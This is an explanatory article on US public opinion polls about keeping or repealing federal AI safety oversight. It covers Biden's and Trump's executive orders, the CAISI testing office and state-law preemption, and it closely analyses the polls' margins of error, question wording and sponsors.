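# US public opinion polling on keeping or repealing AI safety oversight

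## Which oversight was at stake and who polled the public about it

Since 2023 pollsters have asked Americans how far the government should go in overseeing advanced artificial intelligence. Some questions are about whether the government should test the most powerful systems before companies release them or leave safety to the companies. Others are about particular decisions in Washington, such as whether to keep a federal testing office or bar states from regulating AI. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans usually favour oversight. Over the same years, President Biden created federal oversight by executive order, President Trump revoked that order, and members of Congress tried repeatedly to block state AI laws. People who follow the subject disagree about whether public support can protect the oversight that remains. The answer depends largely on what that oversight consisted of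 and how well the polls measured opinion about it.

### The decisions the polls concern

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies that a president can issue, and a later president can cancel, without a vote in Congress. Most of this order set tasks for the agencies, and its demands on AI developers were fairly narrow. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden administration releases artificial intelligence executive order* (2023), the order required red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and reports to the government for certain "dual-use foundation models". These were models that posed a serious risk to security and also met technical criteria, so most AI systems fell outside the rule. The main criterion, a provisional one, was training that took more than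 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any developer had announced at the time. The order did not let officials stop a model's release. Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the title of Trump's order as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions".

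The federal testing office stayed open after the revocation. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office examines unreleased models for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does this under agreements that the major developers entered voluntarily, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

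Neither Biden's order nor the institute required companies to submit models for government testing before release. Poll respondents who support making such testing mandatory therefore want more than the federal government had in place even in 2024.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill containing the state-law moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. But by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language with the same aim, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

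Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Under the order, the Justice Department had to set up a task force with only one job, contesting states' AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant. The order could not itself strike down a state law; the task force would have to persuade a court to do so. States still faced some pressure. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes preemption, said the replacement removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

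Two weaker federal moves followed. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

Between those two moves, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which partly returned the federal government to pre-release testing. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to write classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days of early access before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design this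 arrangement, according to a client alert by Rubin, Gass and colleagues.

The review is voluntary, and the order disclaims any intent to create a licensing or permit system. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier over concerns about stifling innovation, and the only substantive change was a cut in the access period from 90 days to 30. The firm's lawyers wonder whether officials might use those 30 days to extract concessions, which would make the review less voluntary in practice. The review is also narrower than many poll questions, since it covers cyber capabilities but not most of the other dangers that pollsters name.

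### What Congress has passed

CAISI still appears to lack authorization, an act of Congress that would establish it in law and so prevent a president from abolishing it by order. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to authorize it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032 and rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the office for fiscal 2026, but one year's funding does not establish an office in statute.

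As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the bill had become law. If it had, it was most likely as part of the annual defence authorization bill, a long measure to which Congress often attaches provisions on other subjects.

Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November 2026 that the main attempts to override state AI laws in the past year had come from an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act. The draft they released in June would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The bill as introduced bars states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it doesn't affect general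 law, protections for minors or states' own purchasing. In November Trahan called for narrowing preemption further, to "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one.

That rewriting matters because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by late September.

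The June draft would both authorize CAISI and preempt many state laws, according to Roll Call. A legislator might have to accept one to get the other, and a survey with separate questions about each doesn't measure how voters would judge the two together.

### Who asked the questions

Pollsters recruit respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, they randomly select people, usually by home address or telephone number, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often for small rewards, and the pollster weights their answers so that the group resembles the population. Probability panels cost more and take longer to build, so many quick polls on new policy questions use opt-in samples.

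Gallup, the oldest of these pollsters, uses a probability panel recruited by random telephone calls and mailings. It conducts its surveys on AI safety rules with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technological competition, especially with China. This sponsor has no obvious reason to inflate support for regulation, so the findings in favour of rules are harder to dismiss as advocacy.

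The Pew Research Center also uses a probability panel, which it recruits mainly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Pew takes no policy positions. It tends to ask about broad attitudes, such as whether respondents worry more that government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and it repeats questions over the years. Its data are therefore better for tracking changes in opinion than for measuring support for a particular bill.

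YouGov is a commercial firm with a very large opt-in panel. To build a sample, it defines a representative group of Americans, then picks panel members who match that group on traits such as age, education and race. It publishes its own polls and runs surveys for clients, including advocacy groups, so it matters who paid for a given survey and who wrote the questions.

Unlike ordinary pollsters, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asks respondents to read a short briefing on a proposal and rate arguments for and against it before they give a verdict. The Program has used both probability and opt-in samples. Its method measures what people conclude after hearing the arguments, which can differ a good deal from what they would say unprompted or remember at an election.

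The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), founded in 2023, advocates caution in AI development and has asked the most detailed questions about federal oversight. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, and published the results as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The respondents came from opt-in web panels through the supplier Cint Exchange. AIPI weighted the answers by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Most of its policy questions were forced choices that set each option against its strongest objection.

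AIPI also wrote the questionnaire, so an organization that wants a particular answer chose what to ask and which dangers to name. An advocate's poll can still be sound, and AIPI published the full wording of every question, so anyone can check for slant. A smaller difference is that AIPI surveyed likely voters, while Gallup and Pew usually report on all adults, and the two groups may have different views.

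### What a margin of error covers

Every poll that questions a sample will miss the true figure by some amount through the luck of the draw. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters generally quote it for p = 0.5. With 1,007 respondents it comes to 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points.

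AIPI reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points for its June survey, about 1.36 times the margin for a simple random sample of the same size. The difference is probably due to weighting, which makes estimates less precise by counting some respondents more than others. With this margin, the survey's 1,007 interviews are about as precise as roughly 540 from a true random sample.

The margin of error is larger for subgroups. The survey included about 339 Republicans, for whom the formula gives ±5.3 points, or about ±7.2 when scaled up by the same factor. The margin on the gap between the parties is larger still, because it includes the error in both parties' results. AIPI's report gives no count of Democrats, but if there were about as many of them as Republicans, that margin is √(7.2² + 7.2²), or about ±10 points.

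The report nonetheless carries the heading "Partisan differences are negligible", based on gaps of two to six points on its main safety questions. The survey is too small to support that claim. For example, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. The margin of error on the gap between parties is slightly smaller here than when support is near 50%, but it is still about ±9 points, so the true difference could be zero or as much as nine points in either direction. Averaging over many questions does not help much, because the same people answered all of them, and an unusual sample of Republicans would be unusual on every question. To measure the gap to within three points when support is near 50%, a pollster using similar weighting would need about 4,000 respondents from each party.

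Allowing for sampling error alone, the figures rule out a party gap of 20 or 30 points on those questions. Even if the 72% Republican support for testing were seven points too high, it would still be a majority, at 65%. It is fair to read the survey as showing no large party divide, but the sample cannot measure small differences, so it cannot show that the divide is "negligible".

These calculations assume that respondents were selected at random. People choose to join an opt-in panel, and the reported margin of error leaves out any error this causes. Weighting can correct for having too few older voters in a sample, but not for differences between older voters on the panel and other older voters. Those on the panel may be more comfortable with technology, for example, since they fill in online surveys for rewards. Some respondents also answer carelessly. In a 2023 comparison with government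 benchmarks, Pew found opt-in samples about half as accurate as probability panels, though Pew runs a probability panel and so has an interest in that result.

As a check on its methods, AIPI paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of AIPI's questions with identical wording, and the results were close. This is decent evidence that nothing peculiar to AIPI's supplier drove the answers. It is weaker evidence that the answers were right, because YouGov's respondents had also signed themselves up, and any bias common to people who join survey panels would affect both polls.

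## The view that voters in both parties want AI safety testing and rules

People who expect public opinion to protect AI oversight argue that a president or legislator takes a risk by scrapping something that most voters in their own party want to keep. This argument depends on Republicans as well as Democrats wanting oversight, and still wanting it after they hear about its possible downsides. Polls since early 2025 strongly support the claim that Republicans want oversight. The evidence on whether support lasts after people hear about the downsides is more mixed.

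### What the polls found

Gallup found one of the largest majorities in April and May 2025, when it asked adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The majority included 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

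It is less clear what these people wanted to keep. Gallup did not ask about particular rules, and few federal ones existed, since Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 about three months earlier. The question also combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen personal data would have given the same answer as someone worried about bioweapons.

Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before release. 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% chose the government, and 37% chose each company testing its own systems. These figures total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, and those who didn't choose the government weren't necessarily against government tests. But fewer than half chose government testing, the option closest to CAISI, which is a government office. A law requiring companies to hire outside testers would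 fit the answers better.

Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but the summary in its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers AI use, trust and training, and gives no new figure on keeping the rules. The closest thing to an update is a September 2026 survey of 1,202 adults, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed the requirement. The difference between Gallup's earlier 80% and Quinnipiac's 86% is not evidence of growing support, because Gallup asked people to choose between two proposals, while Quinnipiac asked them to accept or reject one.

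Two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to police themselves. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that their measures include third-party safety assessments. The measures are close to what Quinnipiac's respondents supported, except that they are voluntary.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 65% of respondents preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Seventy percent of Democrats and 62% of Republicans supported required review.

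The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports support in both parties for a proposal that goes well beyond testing, a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs, try to anticipate problems, recommend policy and enforce regulation. In a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured the agency. The Program then surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, and majorities of both parties favoured it in every one. The lowest Republican figure was 66%. Some district samples had only about 400 people, so the individual district figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain majorities in all 39 places.

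A year earlier, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents a briefing on fears that bad actors could use AI to take down energy grids and that highly autonomous programs could escape human control. The briefing then presented other experts' views. People who have just read about such fears may be more worried than ordinary voters, even after seeing the counterarguments.

The Program asked about AI programs that make decisions on matters such as insurance claims, loans and hiring, and 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans wanted new ones to pass a government-designed test before being used. The test would look for bias, weak privacy protection and breaches of regulations. CAISI examines a different kind of risk, so these results are only indirect evidence of support for testing whether models can help with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

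In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults a plainer question that mentioned neither dangers nor costs: has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said "too little", including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. When the center surveyed mostly the same people again in June and July, 68% said "too little", including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The overall rise is within the margin of error. In the summer survey, only 9% of Republicans thought the government had done too much, while 31% thought it had done about the right amount.

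This poll is probably the best check on the advocates' polls, because it comes from a probability panel and its wording doesn't push people towards regulation. It also shows a smaller Republican majority than most of the others. The spring figure of 53% was too close to half to be sure of a majority.

Annenberg also asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris, the Democrats' 2024 candidate, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the issues tested; on immigration, inflation and the economy it was about 75 points. So AI regulation is less partisan than the other issues tested, but people who mostly agree about regulation still disagree sharply about which politician should be in charge of it.

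A YouGov poll for the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025 found similar figures on a more demanding question. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. They conclude that the parties are "of one mind", partly because party made no significant difference once they controlled for ideology, income, age and other traits. I would give that last result less weight than the majorities in both parties.

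The parties still differ by 12 points. Ideology overlaps so heavily with party that adjusting for ideology removes much of what most people would call a party difference.

In May 2026, Fox News, whose polls a Democratic and a Republican firm run together, surveyed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% thought regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest, including 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, while 19% overall chose promoting innovation. However, "the public interest" is hard to oppose, and a voter could think that innovation serves it.

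Pollsters on the left and right also get similar results. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found 66% in favour of more regulation and 12% in favour of less. Among Democrats, 74% wanted more, as did 61% of Republicans. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, found in September 2026 that nearly two-thirds of voters favoured government regulation.

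### How much the wording matters

Sceptics could argue that pollsters get these majorities by asking about safety in ways that few people would reject. AIPI's June survey is a good test of this because the same people answered eight differently worded questions about federal oversight.

| What AIPI asked about | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
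| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
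| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Testing by government experts | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

The 78% is best read as an upper limit on support for guardrails, because anyone who wanted even light rules had to choose that option. AIPI described the guardrails as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Under the alternative, "no regulation", developers would face no additional rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts. Few politicians defend that position, and even Trump's June order provides for voluntary review.

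The question about required versus voluntary review is more informative because a government could plausibly do either, and voluntary review is current policy. It gives people who like testing but dislike compulsion an option that suits them. Republican support for the stricter option is 62% on this question, down from 77% on the other but still a clear majority. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions include the counterargument, but neither of these two gave respondents an argument against regulation. Some of the 65% might have chosen differently if they had read one.

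The lowest figure, 59%, comes from a question about government experts testing models by agreement with the companies. AIPI quoted supporters saying the tests would catch serious risks, and critics saying they could give the government too much influence over private firms and slow American AI development. The criticism probably doesn't explain the low figure, because AIPI quoted almost the same criticism when it asked about a bill to require safety tests, and 71% supported the bill.

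Who runs the tests may matter more. Under the bill, companies would run them themselves. Support for testing by government experts was lower than support for the bill by 16 points among Democrats and 13 among independents, but by only seven among Republicans. With Trump in the White House, some voters outside his party may not want his officials examining AI models, though this is a guess because AIPI did not ask for reasons. The order of the questions could also have affected the results. In AIPI's published list, the question on government testing is the first about AI, and the one on the bill comes twenty places later, after several about losing control of AI.

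AIPI's highest support figures deserve the least weight. When it asked people to agree or disagree with statements, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given, and this one included no downside.

A poll question's premise can affect support as much as leaving out a policy's drawbacks. *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), conducted for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked about 750 Republican voters to suppose that national security experts had determined that a new AI system posed a serious cyber or biological threat. In that case, 81% said, the government should have the authority to delay the system's release. In a real case, the company and the experts might well disagree about whether the threat was serious, but respondents were asked to assume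 that the experts had already determined it was.

AIPI also presents its Republican results more favourably than the full data allow. A chart in its report is headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", and lists eight items between 66% and 77%. The heading is wrong, because the chart leaves out government-led standards (61%), required review (62%) and cooperation with other countries on safety standards (49%). Two of the eight items are about keeping AI from foreign adversaries, which isn't oversight of American developers. The chart also omits some statements that more than 80% of Republicans agreed with, so AIPI did not simply choose the highest numbers.

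Across all eight AIPI questions, including the weaker items, Republican support for domestic oversight ranges from 61% to 77%. Wording therefore changes the size of the majority substantially but does not create it. Annenberg also found majority support, at 58%, with a question that mentioned no dangers. Around 60% is a safer estimate of Republican support than the figures near 80% that advocates can quote.

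Republican support for international rules is less consistent. In the Maryland survey, 78% of Republicans favoured a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, but only 49% favoured shared safety standards when AIPI quoted opponents who warned that China would go on developing AI without restrictions. When Fox News asked respondents to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, about six in ten Republicans chose acting independently. The proposals and samples differ, but a gap this wide suggests that many Republicans have no settled view on international rules.

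### Safety and the race with China

Most Americans want their country to be strong in AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found in June 2026 that 43% of adults thought American leadership was extremely or very important and another 34% thought it was somewhat important. The parties differ more on this than on safety rules. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important.

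In September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, found the same pattern in a survey of 2,140 adults from its probability panel. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but the parties differed on competition with other countries. Opponents of oversight who want to win over Republican voters can therefore make the obvious argument that safety rules would let China take the lead in AI.

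Gallup's trade-off question did not test that argument, because it described AI as possibly developing "more slowly", and a country can slow down and still be ahead. Politico asked about falling behind in a September 2026 poll. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to put the American lead first.

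The prospect of falling behind seems to have made the difference, because slowing down is popular when pollsters don't mention that risk. In Quinnipiac's poll the same month, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted companies either to slow AI development or to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it. In answer to separate questions, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, and 81% put safety before innovation. As Claims Journal noted, those answers don't show which priority people would choose if they couldn't have both.

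Most voters favored careful AI development even when a poll question mentioned competition with China. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten preferred careful development, including a majority of Republicans. But Fox presented the lead over China as a benefit of speed and did not tell respondents that the country might lose its lead by being careful.

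Change Research, an online pollster, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most preferred stricter AI safety rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. More Republicans supported the rules than opposed them, though Swartz gives no percentage and the supporters may have been less than half. A year earlier, Change Research had found majority support in each party when it described the cost as American companies becoming less competitive globally.

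The two results may differ because Politico asked about slowing down and Change Research asked about rules. A voter can favour safety tests while doubting that they would delay anything for long. The polls also used different samples and were taken five months apart, so other explanations are possible. A pollster could test whether the wording matters by putting each question to a random half of the same sample.

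If that explanation is right, the Politico result counts more against a pause in AI development than against testing. Trump's June order provides for early access of up to 30 days, and a required review that short would not obviously make the country lose its lead. But opponents of a testing law would tell voters that it would, and support among Republicans would then depend on how many believed them.

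## Polls on repealing the executive order, keeping the testing office and blocking state laws

Polls on three decisions in Washington suggest that support for AI oversight mostly holds when people are asked about a specific order, office or law, but Republican support is weaker than on general questions and depends more on the wording. People who favour safety testing in general may not back a particular measure if they have never heard of it or dislike whoever created it.

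### Executive Order 14110

In late 2023, when the executive order was new, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,132 registered voters and found that 69% supported it and 15% opposed it. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents, which implies a figure in the high seventies for Democrats.

In November 2023 the commercial pollster Ipsos asked about each of the order's provisions separately. *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reported that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards to test that AI systems are safe. More than 70% of each party also supported guidance to keep AI from discriminating against people in housing and other federal programs. The parties divided over more federal money for AI research, which 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported. But a voter could support most of the provisions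 and still want the order repealed because Biden signed it.

Republicans soon had a reason to see the order that way. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Trump promised to cancel it during a rally in Iowa in December 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that the Republican platform pledged in July 2024 to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order". Statements like these are party cues, which tell voters where their party stands.

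The AI Policy Institute asked nearly 1,000 people about repeal that same month. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that 43% of Republicans favoured it, 20 points more than Democrats. It doesn't report how many Republicans wanted to keep the order, so Republican supporters of repeal may have outnumbered opponents. On another question in the survey, 29% of all respondents were unsure. If Republicans were equally unsure about repeal, 28% of them would have wanted to keep the order.

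In the same survey, only 3% of Trump voters wanted a second Trump administration to remove all AI regulations. About as many Trump voters (31%) as Biden voters (30%) wanted regulation to be as strict as possible. The two groups disagreed much more about Biden's order than about how strict the rules should be, most likely because they took cues from their parties.

It is harder to tell whether the cue was Biden's name or Trump's pledge. The timing weakly suggests it was the pledge, because most Republicans supported the order in late 2023, apparently before Trump promised to cancel it. But the institute's summary of the 2023 survey does not give the question's wording, so respondents may not have seen Biden's name. Asking about support for a new order also differs from asking about repeal of an old one. To separate the two cues, a pollster would have to mention Biden to one random group, Trump's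 pledge to another and neither to a third.

There appears to be no poll from January 2025 on the repeal itself. The AI Policy Institute surveyed people from 19 to 21 January, and Trump revoked the order on the 20th, but none of the survey's 12 questions was about the repeal. In February, YouGov published opinions on 14 of Trump's policies in *Policy Support* (2025), but the AI order was not among them. YouGov has asked about many more of his policies since then, so it may have asked about the order.

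The February list did include eliminating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Among Republicans, 40% supported this, 26% opposed it and 34% were unsure. A question on revoking the AI order might have produced similar figures, but the comparison is rough because the parties had been fighting over the bureau for much longer.

With no poll on repeal available, people who wanted to save parts of the order cited more general polls. *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, December 2024) argued that several of the order's provisions were consistent with Trump's own statements, and cited an AI Policy Institute finding that 76% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety measures. That finding is weak evidence about repeal, because the July survey had shown that Republicans could want strict rules and still want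 the order repealed.

Voters seem to have been more relaxed about an order from Trump. In May 2026, when he was expected to sign one on AI safety, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children, surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov. Mitchell (2026), in *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans From Cyber Threats*, reports that 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it, so few Democrats can have objected because Trump was president. But the question mentioned no drawbacks to vetting, which made it easy to support.

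### Authorizing the testing office

The AI Policy Institute has asked twice whether Congress should authorize the federal testing office. Support rose from 56% in January 2025 (*AIPI Toplines*) to 64% in June 2026, but the two questions differed in several ways.

| | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the office | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Description of its work | Evaluates AI and writes voluntary standards, to limit harm to national security, public safety and individual rights | Evaluates American and foreign AI, with a focus on threats like cyberattacks and bioweapons |
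| What authorization would do | Keep the office "regardless of administration" | The same, with a warning that a future administration could "eliminate or weaken it" |
| Arguments quoted | None | One from each side |
| Sample | 1,228 respondents | 1,007 likely voters |
| Support | 56% | 64% |
| Oppose | 12% | 17% |
| Not sure | 32% | 20% |
| Democrats in support | 63% | 67% |
| Republicans in support | 48% | 66% |
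| Independents in support | 57% | 57% |

Republicans account for most of the rise. Their support grew by 18 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. If about a third of the January sample was Republican, the margin of error on the change is roughly ±9 points.

The new wording probably raised support. In January the institute described an office that worked with "diverse communities" and protected individual rights, while in June it stressed bioweapons, cyberattacks and foreign AI systems. The office's new name also replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation". Republicans already cared about national security in the January survey, when 56% of them put keeping powerful models from America's enemies ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate, and 24% said the opposite. The warning about a future administration may also have raised support by giving people a reason to act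 now, though quoting an argument against authorization should have lowered it.

The January survey shows how much a description can matter. After the question in the table, the institute asked the same people about a bill that would authorize the office and also create testing facilities, prize competitions, research datasets and international cooperation. Overall support fell nine points to 47%, a larger change than the eight-point rise between the two surveys. Among Republicans, support fell to 42%.

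The Biden administration, which had created the office, was leaving power in January 2025. By June 2026, Trump's officials had renamed the office, kept it open and signed testing agreements with AI companies. Republicans who knew this might have come to see the office as their own party's work, although neither poll question named a president.

AI Policy Institute figures also show that opposition grew between the two surveys, while the share of people who were unsure fell by 12 points. Among those who gave an opinion, support stayed about the same, at 82% in January 2025 and 79% in June 2026. For Republicans it was 77% and then 79%. The share who were unsure may have fallen partly because likely voters follow politics more closely than other people, and because the June question gave respondents more to base an answer on.

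The rise is therefore poor evidence that Americans, or Republicans in particular, have become more supportive of the office. The lead for authorization is more trustworthy. On the main question, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one both times, overall and among Republicans. But both results came from an organization that wants stronger oversight, and many respondents had probably never heard of the office before reading the description of it. Even after reading it, 38% of Republicans in January 2025 were unsure.

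### Blocking state laws

Most polls on blocking state AI laws come from groups that had already taken a side. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, led a coalition of 77 organizations against the moratorium on state laws. It and the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters in May 2025, as reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025).

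The Institute for Family Studies, whose scholars had also criticized the moratorium, polled 763 voters with YouGov in June 2025 for *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). It polled again in November, when the House majority leader was considering adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill, and published the results as *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*. Also in November, the progressive group Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters for *National AI Toplines* (2025).

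| Poll | Proposal | All voters against | Republicans or Trump voters against | Republicans or Trump voters for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state regulation, in the budget bill | 59% | 50% | 31% |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Ten-year ban on state regulation | 55% | 44% | 23% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Ban on state regulation, in a military spending bill | 57% | 43% | 25% |
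| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Ban on states passing their own AI laws | 52% | 47% | 41% |

In every poll, more people opposed the ban than supported it, even among Republicans. The Institute for Family Studies used the plainest wording, asking in June only whether people supported or opposed legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Only 18% of voters supported it. Slanted wording is therefore unlikely to explain the ban's unpopularity, although some of Common Sense Media's statements were slanted. It reported that 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

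Republican opposition was less solid than the sponsors suggested. The Institute for Family Studies said in November that "majorities across parties" rejected blocking state laws, but only 43% of Trump voters did. About a third of Trump voters were unsure, similar to the 33% that the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reported for June. The public as a whole may also be less opposed than voters are. When YouGov asked 14,928 adults on 26 November 2025 about the federal government blocking state AI laws, neither support nor opposition exceeded 50%.

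Identifying the parties' positions may have widened the partisan gap in Demand Progress's survey. The first question about the proposed ban named no party, and Republicans favoured letting states make their own laws by 47% to 41%. A later question gave the parties' positions (Republicans wanted to put the policy in the defence bill and Democrats opposed this) and quoted an argument from each. This time, 32% of Republicans agreed with the Democrats that the ban should stay out of the bill, while 44% said Congress shouldn't block a policy that could increase innovation. Among Democrats, support for the states' side rose from 57% to 65%, and the gap between the parties grew from 10 points to 33.

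Most of the Republicans who stopped siding with the states seem to have become unsure, since support for the ban rose by only three points. Besides party labels, the later question added references to the defence bill, national security and innovation, and about 400 people who answered the first question did not answer this one. Still, a large party gap opened on a question that had divided voters only slightly, much as it did over Biden's order.

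### The case for one national standard

A developer usually releases the same AI model across the whole country. If states set conflicting rules for how to build or test it, the company can't easily make a different version for each state. It will tend to follow the rules of the strictest large state, whose legislature then makes policy for millions of people who never elected it. Tracking many sets of rules also burdens small companies most, because large ones can spread the cost over more customers. And the federal government has intelligence agencies and classified information that states lack, which matter when testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

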